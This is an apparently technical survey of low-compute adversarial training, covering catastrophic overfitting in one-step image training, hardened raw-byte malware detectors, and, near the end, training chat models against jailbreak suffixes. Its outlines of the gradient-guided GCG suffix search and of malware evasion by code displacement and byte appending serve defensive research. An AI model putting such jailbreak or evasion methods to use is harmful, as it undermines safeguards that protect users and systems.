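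The formulas also show ways to save computation. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.6% with the same training compute that an earlier network with 267 million parameters used to reach 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps throughout, so their results don't show whether one-step training would do better at this scale. Based on the number of passes per image, one-step training could process about five times as many images with the same compute, provided it did not collapse during such a long run.

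## Why one-step training can collapse against stronger attacks

A network in one-step adversarial training can gain robustness for many passes through the data and then lose nearly all of it within a single pass. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10, using one-step FGSM with a limit of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass, the network's accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, fell from 40.1% to 0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and accuracy on unaltered images stays high when it happens.

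Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the same kind of collapse more closely by saving the network every 25 batches. Most of the drop happened within 75 batches. Over 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A defender who monitored only the training loss and accuracy on unaltered images would not notice the collapse.

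### Robust overfitting and gradient masking

Robust overfitting is a slower problem that also affects multi-step training. The network keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on attacked test images. In Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, a network's robust accuracy peaked at 47.8% during PGD training and fell to 42.5% by the end. Either problem can occur without the other. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, ran a one-step method for much longer than usual, and its robust accuracy fell from 48.5% to 36.6% with no sudden collapse.

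Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients lead attacks away from adversarial examples that still exist, so the attacks fail and the model looks robust. Some defences cause this by design or by accident, for example by adding a processing step with no useful gradient. Catastrophic overfitting results in a milder form of masking that stops only attacks with few steps. Pan found that three PGD steps of 2/255 left a collapsed network with 86% accuracy, but ten steps broke it. The network's gradients still lead to adversarial examples if an attack follows them for enough steps.

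### A step that jumps over the danger

Suppose an attacker can move an image by up to 8 levels out of 255 in the direction that FGSM chooses, and that moving it by *t* levels gives a loss of

$$L(t)=0.3+0.5\,t-0.065\,t^2$$

The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. At the original image the loss is 0.3, so *p* is 74%. The slope there is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to *t* = 8, where the loss is only 0.14 and *p* has risen to 87%. PGD with steps of 2 reaches *t* = 2, where *p* is 35%, and then *t* = 4, where it is 28%. With only two classes, both of these points are adversarial examples, and FGSM steps past them.

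One-step training would use the image at *t* = 8, which the network already classifies confidently, so there is little to correct. It would not train on the image at *t* = 4, where the loss is high. PGD training would find that point and lower the loss there.

Teymourian and colleagues found this shape in a real network that had collapsed. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they attacked it with an FGSM step of 2/255 but stayed high with a step of 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network has learned to resist changes of particular sizes instead of all changes up to the limit.

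### How the loss becomes curved

FGSM relies on the loss being locally linear, meaning that its gradient is the same everywhere within the perturbation limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. Alignment is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data.

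Andriushchenko and Flammarion then reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with a single layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. One filter had become an edge detector, which greatly amplifies faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. This is strong evidence that the filter was responsible for the collapse in that network, but they could not find any such filters in deep networks.

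The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* focuses on "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the attack than before, like the image at *t* = 8 above. Training on them distorts the network's decision boundary, and the distorted boundary produces more of them. This feedback loop could explain why the collapse is so fast.

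The loop probably starts with images that are hard for the network to classify. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* sorted each batch by the network's confidence in the correct answer and doubled the perturbation limit to 16/255 for one quarter of the images. Training remained stable when this was the most confident quarter, but larger changes to low-confidence images made it prone to collapse. Pan likewise found that the first images to lose robustness were those the network had classified by the narrowest margins. In a second, independent training run, the images lost robustness in a partly similar order.

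Wei and colleagues measured how much a network uses features that help to identify more than one class, as wheels do for both cars and trucks. Their index fell from 25.6 to 9.0 during robust overfitting, and to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting. The one-step measurements come from only three points in training, so they can't show whether the drop came before the collapse. Because the index also falls during robust overfitting, which is gradual, the drop doesn't explain why the collapse is sudden.

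### Labels hidden in the attack

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. Here the pattern would be the information about the correct label that FGSM's changes carry, the weakness that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio called label leaking.

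To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the pattern typical of each class. With perturbations limited to 16/255, one-step training with a random start had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty and 14.8% with it. They also found that collapsed networks had some weights far from the average for their layer. Penalizing these outliers also prevented the collapse, but an ordinary penalty on all large weights did not.

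These results are suggestive, but a penalty can stabilize training for reasons unrelated to the pattern it targets. Another of their findings fits the backdoor explanation less well. The attack's changes to different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped almost completely afterwards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that class-specific patterns make up only a small part of the changes for one of the methods they studied.

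### Drift that training does not correct

Pan compared the weights during the collapse with a running average of their recent values. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness to ten-step PGD. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back. The averaged weights kept their robustness throughout the collapse.

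A flat training loss explains why the network doesn't recover, but not why it first moves in a harmful direction. Pan models the movement as the result of random noise in training, which averaging cancels out, but acknowledges that plain FGSM training also has a systematic push. All three plain FGSM runs collapsed between the 19th and 21st passes, which would be surprising if the drift were random. Pan's more elaborate one-step method collapsed in half of its runs, which looks more like chance.

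### What would distinguish the explanations

Several of these explanations are compatible. An FGSM step can lower the loss only if the loss is curved along the step, so abnormal examples are a sign of lost linearity. The weight-drift explanation describes how the parameters reach that state. The disappearance of shared features may be a consequence, because once FGSM examples become harmless, the network is in effect training on unaltered images, and Wei and colleagues found that ordinary training also makes little use of shared features. Measuring those features every few batches would show whether they disappear before the robustness does.

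Researchers disagree mainly about what pushes the network towards collapse. One explanation is that it learns to read labels from the attack's changes to the image. If so, adding changes calculated for "dog" to a picture of a cat should make a collapsing network answer "dog". The other explanation is that the network learns to resist only one step length. In that case, the borrowed changes should have no such effect, and varying the step length should prevent the collapse even though the attack still uses the correct label. Some of the remedies below vary the changes while using the correct label, and they often work. This favors the second explanation, although the randomness they add could also blur a pattern that reveals the label.

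To test whether random drift causes the collapse, researchers could restart training several times from the same weights, saved shortly before a collapse, with the batches in a different order each time. If drift is the cause, the runs should collapse at very different times or not at all.

### Keeping the gradient steady

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion developed, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls:

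$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\;\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

Here η is a random change within the limit. Training requires differentiating this penalty with respect to the parameters, and because the penalty itself contains a gradient, this takes about three times as long as FGSM training. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, using the same limit in training and testing.

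| Training method | Robust accuracy, limit 8/255 | Robust accuracy, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Free | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign helped most at 16/255, where the other fast methods collapsed. Two-step PGD also collapsed in some runs, so the problem isn't limited to one-step training. But at 8/255, two-step PGD was slightly more robust than GradAlign. It uses three forward-backward passes per update, compared with two for FGSM, and should take only about half as long as GradAlign.

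N-FGSM, from de Jorge and colleagues, adds stronger noise to the image before the FGSM step and does not clip the result. With a limit of 8, the noise can move each pixel by up to 16 levels, and the FGSM step moves it by another 8. Without clipping, the training image always reflects the direction of the gradient, which clipping would often erase. For example, if the noise raises a pixel by 16, the FGSM step leaves it either 24 or 8 above its original value, and clipping at 8 makes these two outcomes identical.

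Training with N-FGSM takes no longer than training with FGSM. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM and GradAlign both reached 48.1% robust accuracy, but N-FGSM was slightly less accurate on unaltered images (80.6% versus 81.9%). At 16/255, N-FGSM scored 19.0% under AutoAttack and GradAlign 18.4%.

N-FGSM's success is evidence against an earlier explanation of why random starts help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that a random start mainly makes the average change smaller, which keeps it where the loss is still nearly linear. In support, they showed that FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no randomness did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% compared with 45.6%). But N-FGSM makes larger changes than an ordinary random start and is more stable. De Jorge and colleagues also found that larger FGSM steps without noise still led to collapse, so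 the noise itself must help.

Noise may help partly by making the loss more linear. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) compared noise with three other ways of varying training images, such as cutting out parts of them or mixing them together. Only noise increased local linearity. N-FGSM may therefore have much the same effect as GradAlign without the extra computation.

### Adjusting the step and its target

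Another approach is to shorten the step when the loss is curved. The simplest version uses a smaller fixed step, so the network never trains on the largest changes an attacker can make. Kim, Lee and Lee proposed checking several points along the step. Pan and Yao list this method as SSAT in their benchmark. De Jorge and colleagues could not prevent collapse at large limits using it, even with twice as many checks. Multiplying each pixel's change by a random number between 0 and 1 prevented collapse at every limit they tried and gave better robust accuracy.

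SORA, from Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how long the step should be. In the worked example, the slope of the loss is 0.5 at the original image and −0.54 after a step of 8. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero after 8 × 0.5/1.04, or about 3.8 levels, which is where the loss is highest. SORA is a second-order method because it uses this change in slope, but it avoids the expensive calculation of second derivatives. Its formula for the longest step is

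$$\alpha^{*}=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

where *v* is the slope after the step divided by the slope before it, averaged over recent batches. The constant α₀ is 0.02, or about 5 levels, and α_max is twice the perturbation limit. If *v* is 0.9, the loss is nearly linear and SORA uses the maximum of 16 levels. If *v* is −1.08, as in the example, it uses about 2.5. It then gives each pixel a random step between zero and that length, so the network can't prepare for one particular size.

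SORA needs almost no extra computation because it reuses the gradients from before and after the step. The angle between these two gradients also gives early warning of collapse. In one FGSM run, the gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* instead adjusts the limit for each image, from 4/255 when the network has little confidence in the correct answer to 12/255 when it has a lot. In a preliminary experiment, reducing the limit to 4/255 for only the 1/32 of each batch with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on unaltered images by about one percentage point and accuracy under PGD by half a point.

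AAER, the method in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, adds a penalty that discourages abnormal examples. The benchmark results Pan lists suggest the penalty adds little to N-FGSM at 8/255. The two combined scored 47.4% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 47.8% for N-FGSM alone. On Tiny ImageNet, the combination averaged 8.7%, compared with 18.8%, and its results varied so much between runs that some runs had probably collapsed.

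Pan's remedy lets the collapse begin and then reverses it. Whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best, training resets the weights to their running average. Pan applied this to the elaborate one-step method that had collapsed in half of its runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%, the same as PGD training with weight averaging. Each run took about an hour, compared with two hours for PGD training and 40 to 50 minutes for the best earlier one-step methods. Four runs are too few to rule out a substantial risk of collapse. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, waiting for a fall of 10 points reduced the final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%.

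### Where the remedies still fail

SVHN, in the table below, is a collection of photographs of house numbers, and PathMNIST consists of microscope images of colon tissue.

| Remedy | Where training still failed |
|---|---|
| Random start | CIFAR-10 at 10/255; SVHN at 8/255 |
| GradAlign | CIFAR-100 at 6/255 to 12/255 with a larger network and the usual penalty; CIFAR-10 at 16/255 in one study |
| N-FGSM | SVHN at 12/255 with the usual noise; CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with a larger network and the usual noise; PathMNIST at 8/255; CIFAR-100 at 32/255 |
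| AAER | PathMNIST at 8/255 |
| SORA | No failures in the main tests, which used 8/255 |
| Resetting to averaged weights | Plain FGSM training at 8/255 |

The researchers fixed some of these failures by changing the settings. For example, De Jorge and colleagues used stronger noise for N-FGSM and a larger penalty for GradAlign on CIFAR-100. Different settings may also explain why GradAlign at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 was stable for Andriushchenko and Flammarion but collapsed in all three runs by Zhao and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion made the penalty ten times as strong at 16/255 as at 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues found that their usual setting for 8/255 was too weak when training lasted longer.

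Whether a remedy is safe depends on the data as well as the limit. At 8/255, N-FGSM works on CIFAR-10, but on PathMNIST Teymourian and colleagues measured only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for both N-FGSM and AAER, compared with 35.5% for SORA. They searched for settings that would make the older methods work well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets, but found none. SORA's adaptive step seems to matter mainly on difficult data. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the longest step allowed, while on PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%.

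Avoiding a collapse also doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. N-FGSM remained stable at 24/255 on CIFAR-10, but the network correctly classified only 40% of unaltered images and 15% of attacked ones.

### Testing with stronger attacks

A defender should use stronger attacks than those used in training, both to test a network and to choose which version of it to keep. Choosing by accuracy under FGSM would favor a collapsed network, since that accuracy roughly doubles in the collapse. Choosing by accuracy under PGD can recover a version from before the collapse, but that version may have had too little training. In tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion at 16/255, the best version from random-start training reached 22.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

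Adding a few steps to the test may not reveal the full collapse. Zhao and colleagues tested a collapsed network trained with another one-step method at 16/255. It scored 71.2% under FGSM, 13.1% under ten-step PGD, 3.1% under 50-step PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. A defender who stopped at ten steps would have concluded that the network was still somewhat robust. One of the four attacks in AutoAttack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients can't protect a network from it.

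A stronger attack can also show whether a remedy has only hidden the problem by masking gradients. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched from PGD to AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy fell by about three percentage points for GradAlign and two for a random start. If GradAlign had only masked gradients, its accuracy should have fallen much further. They also tested at higher numerical precision than they trained at, because rounding errors in the gradients can make a network look more robust than it is.

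Regular checks during training can still miss a collapse. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the 1,000 held-out images even though the network had lost its robustness on the test set. The finished network therefore needs a separate test with a strong attack, on images not used to train it or to choose which version to keep.

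## Training on weakened versions of the same attack: malware detection

A one-step attack on an image takes little compute because almost any small change to the pixel values still leaves a valid image. Changing one byte of a program without accounting for the others usually breaks it, so an attacker has to search for changes that keep the program working, and this search takes most of the time. A defender can still produce training examples with less compute by running the same attack for less time or letting it change less of the file. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, tested whether detectors trained on such examples resist the full-strength attack.

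### Detecting malware from raw bytes

Many malware detectors use features chosen by experts, such as the libraries a program relies on. A raw-byte detector instead takes the file itself as input, as a sequence of numbers from 0 to 255. MalConv, the neural network in the main experiments, takes up to about two million bytes. It converts each byte into eight learned numbers, which lets an attacker use gradients to guide an attack, and outputs a score for how malicious the file looks. It never runs the program, so it can't detect behavior that appears only at run time.

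The data consisted of 278,316 Windows programs. Lucas and colleagues labeled a program malicious if at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged it and harmless if none had. This leaves out programs flagged by 1 to 39 engines, which are probably the hardest to classify. They set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of harmless programs (the false positive rate) and measured the share of malicious programs it caught (the true positive rate). Before adversarial training, MalConv caught 96.1%. An attack succeeds if it lowers a malicious program's score below the threshold.

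The study used three kinds of attack. Rewriting replaces pieces of code with others that do the same thing. Displacement moves code to another part of the file and fills the gap with material that has no effect. Appending adds bytes to the end of the file, where they never run. All three use the detector's gradient to choose changes that make the program look harmless, so they require a copy of the detector. For displacement and appending, the perturbation budget limits how much the file may grow, and was set to 1%, 3% and 5% in the tests. Averaged over these budgets, displacement fooled the original detector 90% of the time and appending 84%. Rewriting, which has no budget, succeeded 26% of the time.

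### From 31 years to a few days

In earlier work, the rewriting attack made up to 200 passes through each program, called iterations, and took an average of 4,424 seconds. One pass through the training data required 55,000 batches, each with four altered programs and four originals. At that speed, generating the altered programs would have taken

$$4{,}424 \times 4 \times 55{,}000 \approx 973\text{ million seconds},$$

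or about 31 years.

Lucas and colleagues stopped the rewriting and displacement attacks after 1, 3, 5 or 10 iterations. They found that a few unusual files took days, and fixed the code responsible. That fix and other improvements cut the time for five iterations of rewriting from 2,116 seconds to 132, and for five iterations of displacement from 233 seconds to 63. Appending took only 1 to 5 seconds per file, so they kept that attack's limit of 200 iterations and weakened it only by reducing its budget.

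More than 140 workers on 13 servers then generated examples in parallel. Each worker fetched the latest version of the detector before attacking a file. Training took between one and ten days. Running in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Generating 220,000 displacement examples at 63 seconds each still takes 160 worker-days.

The team also prepared about 126,000 programs for attack, compared with 200 in earlier work. With only a few source programs, a detector could learn to recognize each one by the parts the attacks can't change, and would appear robust without having learned anything useful about other malware.

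### Short attacks in training, long attacks in testing

For the main test, Lucas and colleagues attacked each detector with 100 malicious programs that were not in its training data. They allowed up to 200 iterations and repeated every attack five times. The table shows the results for displacement.

| Iterations in training | Time per training example | Success rate of displacement attacks |
|---|---|---|
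| No adversarial training | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 seconds | 30% |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 16% |
| 5 | 63 seconds | 13% |
| 10 | 101 seconds | 9% |

Training with one iteration achieved about three quarters of the reduction that training with ten did, in 28% of the time. These success rates are probably averages over versions of the detector saved at different points in training. The best single version, trained with ten iterations for the full 55,000 batches, reduced displacement's success rate to 5%. Training on rewriting attacks also reduced their success rate, from 26% to 18% with one iteration and to 7% with ten.

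Short attacks probably make good training examples because the early iterations produce most of an attack's effect. Against the original detector, most displacement attacks succeeded in a single iteration, and about a third of the successful rewriting attacks did so within five. An attack that stops early also goes through the same steps as the full attack up to that point. This may be why training with a single iteration did not cause the collapse seen with FGSM, whose one large step can skip the most harmful changes.

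Most of the robustness came early in training. After 10,000 batches, displacement's success rate had fallen to 21%, averaged over the four iteration limits, and the remaining 45,000 batches lowered it only to 14%. However, the detectors caught 89.8% of unaltered malware after 10,000 batches, compared with 94.8% at the end. Stopping early would therefore save most of the computation, but it would weaken both ordinary detection and protection against displacement.

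### Smaller budgets

Detectors trained on displacement with a 1% budget were nearly as robust as those trained on all three budgets. Averaged over the three test budgets, displacement succeeded 20% of the time against the 1%-budget detectors and 16% of the time against the three-budget detectors. The 1%-budget detectors also caught slightly more unaltered malware, 95.5% versus 95.0%.

Training on appended bytes with a 1% budget also helped against larger budgets, but the protection weakened as the budget grew. In the most robust version, the attack's success rate fell from 65% to 19% at a budget of 1%, from 90% to 37% at 3%, and from 95% to 50% at 5%. Similarly, training language models on short attacks protects them against longer ones.

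When training included the larger appending budgets, the detector caught only 17% of unaltered malware, and appending attacks succeeded 94% of the time, more often than before training. Keeping false alarms at 0.1% required a threshold so high that most unaltered malware scored below it. Simulating a stronger attacker in training also failed to improve the classifier in the Twitter spam study, when the widest boxes were used.

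### Random changes and files that don't run

Choosing changes at random is a less effective way to save effort. Training on random displacements reduced the displacement attack's success rate from 90% to 78%, while training on displacements guided by the gradient, also with up to five iterations, reduced it to 13%. For appended bytes, training on random changes reduced the success rate from 84% to 79%, and training on guided changes reduced it to 30%. Training on random rewriting had no effect, although that detector trained for only 25,000 batches.

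Random changes also save little time, because the attack still has to keep the program working. For displacement and appending, guided examples took only 12% to 20% longer to make than random ones. Guided rewriting took 132 seconds, compared with 478 for random rewriting.

Dropping the requirement that altered programs still work saves much more computation. The Greedy method finds the bytes that most affect the detector's score and changes them to the most misleading values, even if this breaks the file. With a budget of 1% of the file's bytes, Greedy training reduced the success rate of displacement attacks from 90% to 67%, of appending attacks from 84% to 54%, and of rewriting attacks from 26% to 22%. But the detector caught only 86% of unaltered malware, the lowest rate of any training type with a 1% budget. Lucas and colleagues suggest this is because the broken files differ most from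 real programs.

### Protection against other attacks

Training on one attack sometimes helped against the others. The table compares detectors after 55,000 training batches. The rows for displacement and rewriting show averages over detectors trained with 1, 3, 5 and 10 iterations of the attack. The last row shows a detector trained on equal shares of all three attacks, with up to five iterations of displacement and rewriting.

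| Training examples | Displacement succeeds | Rewriting succeeds | Appending succeeds | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Rewriting | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95.4% |
| Appending, 1% budget | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| Greedy, 1% budget | 67% | 22% | 54% | 86% |
| All three attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

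Training on displacement attacks worked almost as well against rewriting attacks as training on rewriting attacks did, possibly because both attacks change code. Training on rewriting attacks did almost nothing against appending attacks.

The number of iterations used in training mattered more for transfer to appending than for protection against displacement itself. Training with one iteration of displacement lowered appending's success rate only from 84% to 79%, while training with ten lowered it to 55%. This is probably because later iterations improve the filler that displacement inserts, making it more like the misleading bytes in an appending attack. A defender who expects only displacement can therefore save a lot of time by using one iteration, but a defender who also hopes to stop appending would lose most of the protection that ten iterations give against it.

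Combined training gave the best protection against appending and came close to the best results against the other two attacks. Lucas and colleagues also tested the detector trained this way on changes it had not seen in training, such as renaming or adding sections of a file. It caught 49% of the altered programs, compared with 23% for the original detector. Several of those changes sometimes break the program, so a real attacker might succeed less often.

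The loss in ordinary detection is worthwhile only if attackers disguise enough of their malware. Both detectors have the same false positive rate, so the formula from Samsinger and colleagues applies to malicious programs alone. Combined training catches 4.9 percentage points less unaltered malware but 76 points more displaced malware, so it catches more overall once attackers use displacement on about 6% of malicious programs. If they use only rewriting, which rarely fooled the original detector, the threshold is about 27%. With displacement training, the threshold for displacement attacks is less than 2%.

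### Limits of the tests

A test with 100 programs can establish only large differences. If the programs were a random sample, a measured success rate of 9% would be consistent with a true rate between about 5% and 16%. Repeating each attack five times reduces the randomness in the attack but not the uncertainty from having so few programs. The fall from 90% to 30% is clearly real, but the difference between five and ten training iterations is much less certain. The test programs were all smaller than 512 KB, and the original detector had flagged each of them with high confidence.

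Lucas and colleagues repeated the displacement and rewriting experiments on AvastNet, a detector that reads only the first 512 KB of a file. Training on weakened attacks again protected well against their full versions, but much less well against appending. In later figures for the most robust AvastNet detector trained on displacement, appending still succeeded 94% of the time on average, down from 99%.

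No detector in the study trained on the full 200 iterations of displacement or rewriting, so there is no direct measurement of what is lost by training on weaker attacks. Lucas and colleagues estimated that full training could take months or years. Displacement alone may take less time. Each extra iteration added about 8 seconds, so 200 iterations would take about 27 minutes per example, and full training about a month on the same 140 workers.

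Such a run could lower displacement's success rate by at most another 9 percentage points, since ten iterations already cut it to 9%. It might help more against appending, where protection was still improving as the number of iterations rose.

The results also cover only known attacks with fixed limits. They don't show how much more effort an attacker would need to get a particular program past the hardened detector, because nobody raised the limits or extended the search until every attack succeeded. All three main attacks follow gradients, so some of the apparent robustness could come from gradient masking.

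In other malware studies, detectors remained vulnerable after training on adversarial examples. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) retrained MalConv on examples from its own attack, and that attack still succeeded 51% of the time. A weaker search can also differ from a stronger one in method, not only in length. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained Android malware detectors against one search method and found that a better one still evaded them 62% of the time, even though both could make the same changes.

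### Training in hours instead of months

The combined detector required about 15 million seconds of computation, or 173 days on one worker. In a follow-up paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), Lucas, Lin and colleagues returned to the Greedy method, which takes less computation, and tried to fix its poor accuracy and limited protection.

Their version, GreedyBlock, puts the misleading bytes in one to five continuous blocks instead of scattering them through the file. This makes the examples more like displacement and appending attacks, although the altered files still don't run. Each batch contains only one altered file, which leaves more ordinary programs to learn from. Dropout randomly hides parts of the input and of the network's internal signals during training, so the detector can't rely on a few bytes. Some versions used budgets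 as low as 0.25%, and training lasted up to three passes through the data.

The next table compares the best GreedyBlock detector with the combined detector. The ranges cover budgets from 1% to 5%.

| | Combined training | Best GreedyBlock |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting succeeds | 13% | 10% |
| Displacement succeeds | 10–21% | 5–16% |
| Appending succeeds | 9–33% | 8–17% |
| Unaltered malware caught | 91% | 96% |
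| Computation | 14.96 million seconds | 929,000 seconds |

Lucas and colleagues define robustness as one minus the success rate of the most effective attack, which gives 0.67 for combined training and 0.83 for GreedyBlock. Training this detector takes about 258 hours, or nearly 11 days, but needs only a single server without a graphics processor.

This is a striking improvement, but the comparison favors GreedyBlock in two ways. The team trained 375 versions, covering 125 combinations of dropout and budget, each saved after one, two and three passes. They chose the most robust version using the same 100 programs that produced the figures above, so some of its lead could be luck. The 929,000 seconds also exclude the computation for the other versions, and training times in the search ranged from under 100,000 seconds to over a million. The whole search may well have used more computation than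 the combined detector, although a defender who can reuse the settings wouldn't need to repeat it.

The study also doesn't show which change to the Greedy method helped most. Versions with dropout but no altered files had low robustness, so dropout alone can't explain the result, but the study did not compare blocks with scattered bytes with all else equal. On AvastNet, the best GreedyBlock detector was again far more robust than one trained on displacement, which scored only 0.01 because appending still worked against it. The paper gives the GreedyBlock detector's robustness as 0.88 in a table but 0.71 in the text.

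### Cheaper testing

Even with faster training, testing still takes a large share of the computation. In the 2023 study, testing each detector took an average of 17 days of computation. The 2024 paper reduces this time by using linear regression to predict robustness from quick measurements, including the success rate of appending attacks, the size of the detector's gradients and its accuracy on unaltered programs.

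In one experiment, Lucas and colleagues discarded detectors that caught less than 80% of unaltered malware, which left 246. They ran the full attacks on 49 of these and used the results to predict the robustness of the other 197. The predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with measured robustness. Attacking only the 10% of detectors with the highest predicted robustness almost always found the best one, so the team needed to attack 69 detectors instead of 375.

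Predictions also helped decide which detectors to stop training early, which saved about 40% of the training. They worked much better for eliminating poor detectors than for choosing among good ones. Among the 12 detectors that reached the final stage, the correlation was only 0.06, so a defender still has to run the computationally intensive attacks on those.

### Replication

The 2024 study comes from largely the same team and uses the same data and test programs, so it is not an independent replication. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors but left out adversarial training because it was too slow. They also considered it impractical to reproduce the 2023 training exactly, because some of the attack code was unavailable or incomplete. *RoMA* (2025) reports good results from fast adversarial training on raw bytes, but for identifying the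 group behind a piece of malware, not for detecting malware.

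## Training language models on short or low-compute attacks

Altering text raises the same difficulty as altering a program file, because a word can't change by a small amount. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can shift a pixel's value by 3% but can only replace a token with another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and the attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them.

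Most research on this problem concerns chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an altered request that gets an answer anyway, so it is an adversarial example whose correct class is "refuse". Many jailbreaks append a suffix, a string of tokens that often looks like gibberish, and the perturbation budget is then the suffix's length. The standard search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist swaps of single tokens, runs the model on each candidate, keeps the best and repeats. It has to run the model because the gradient is only reliable for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change.

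*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts the passes through the model that different attacks require. Five GCG steps with 512 candidates per step take 2,570 passes, so a 500-step attack takes more than 250,000. Ten PGD steps on a continuous input take 20. R2D2, the first adversarial training method to make large language models robust to several kinds of attack, runs only five GCG steps at a time and stores the suffixes to improve them later.

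### The square-root claim

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more memory and time to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that a defender can protect a model against suffixes of *M* tokens by training it on much shorter ones, with length proportional to √*M*.

The proof concerns a much simpler problem than jailbreaking. A prompt contains *N* solved examples followed by a query. In each prompt, a hidden set of weights *w* turns an input *x*ᵢ into an answer *y*ᵢ = *w*·*x*ᵢ, and the model must infer the query's answer from the examples. If the examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, the answer for 4 is 12. The attacker appends *M* more examples and shifts each of their inputs by up to ε without changing the answers. The example 2 → 6 might become 1 → 6, which suggests multiplying by 6 instead of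 3. Each appended example represents one suffix token.

The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different tokens. After training, its prediction for a query *x*_q is

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{N+M} y_i\,x_i^{\top}A\,x_q$$

where *A* is a matrix set by training. Adversarial training should choose *A* to minimize the error under the worst possible shifts, but that worst case is hard to calculate. Fu and colleagues instead minimize a surrogate loss, a formula that is never lower than the true worst-case loss and has a solution they can write down. When the inputs are single numbers with a variance of 1 and the prompt is long, the solution is roughly

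$$A\approx\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon^2\psi},\qquad \psi=\left(\frac{M_{\text{train}}}{N+M_{\text{train}}}\right)^2$$

Training on attacks lowers *A* from close to 1, so the model responds less to every example, including the attacker's. For instance, if each prompt has 90 ordinary examples and 10 shifted ones, and ε is 10, then ψ is 0.01 and *A* is 1/2.

For inputs made up of *d* numbers, Fu and colleagues prove that the error under a test suffix of length *M*_test is at most

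$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where *O* hides constant factors. Only the last term depends on the lengths of the suffixes. The damage from the attack grows in proportion to (*M*_test/*N*)² and to *A*². Training keeps *A* below a multiple of (*N*/*M*_train)², so *A*² contributes *N*⁴/*M*_train⁴, and multiplying the two gives the last term.

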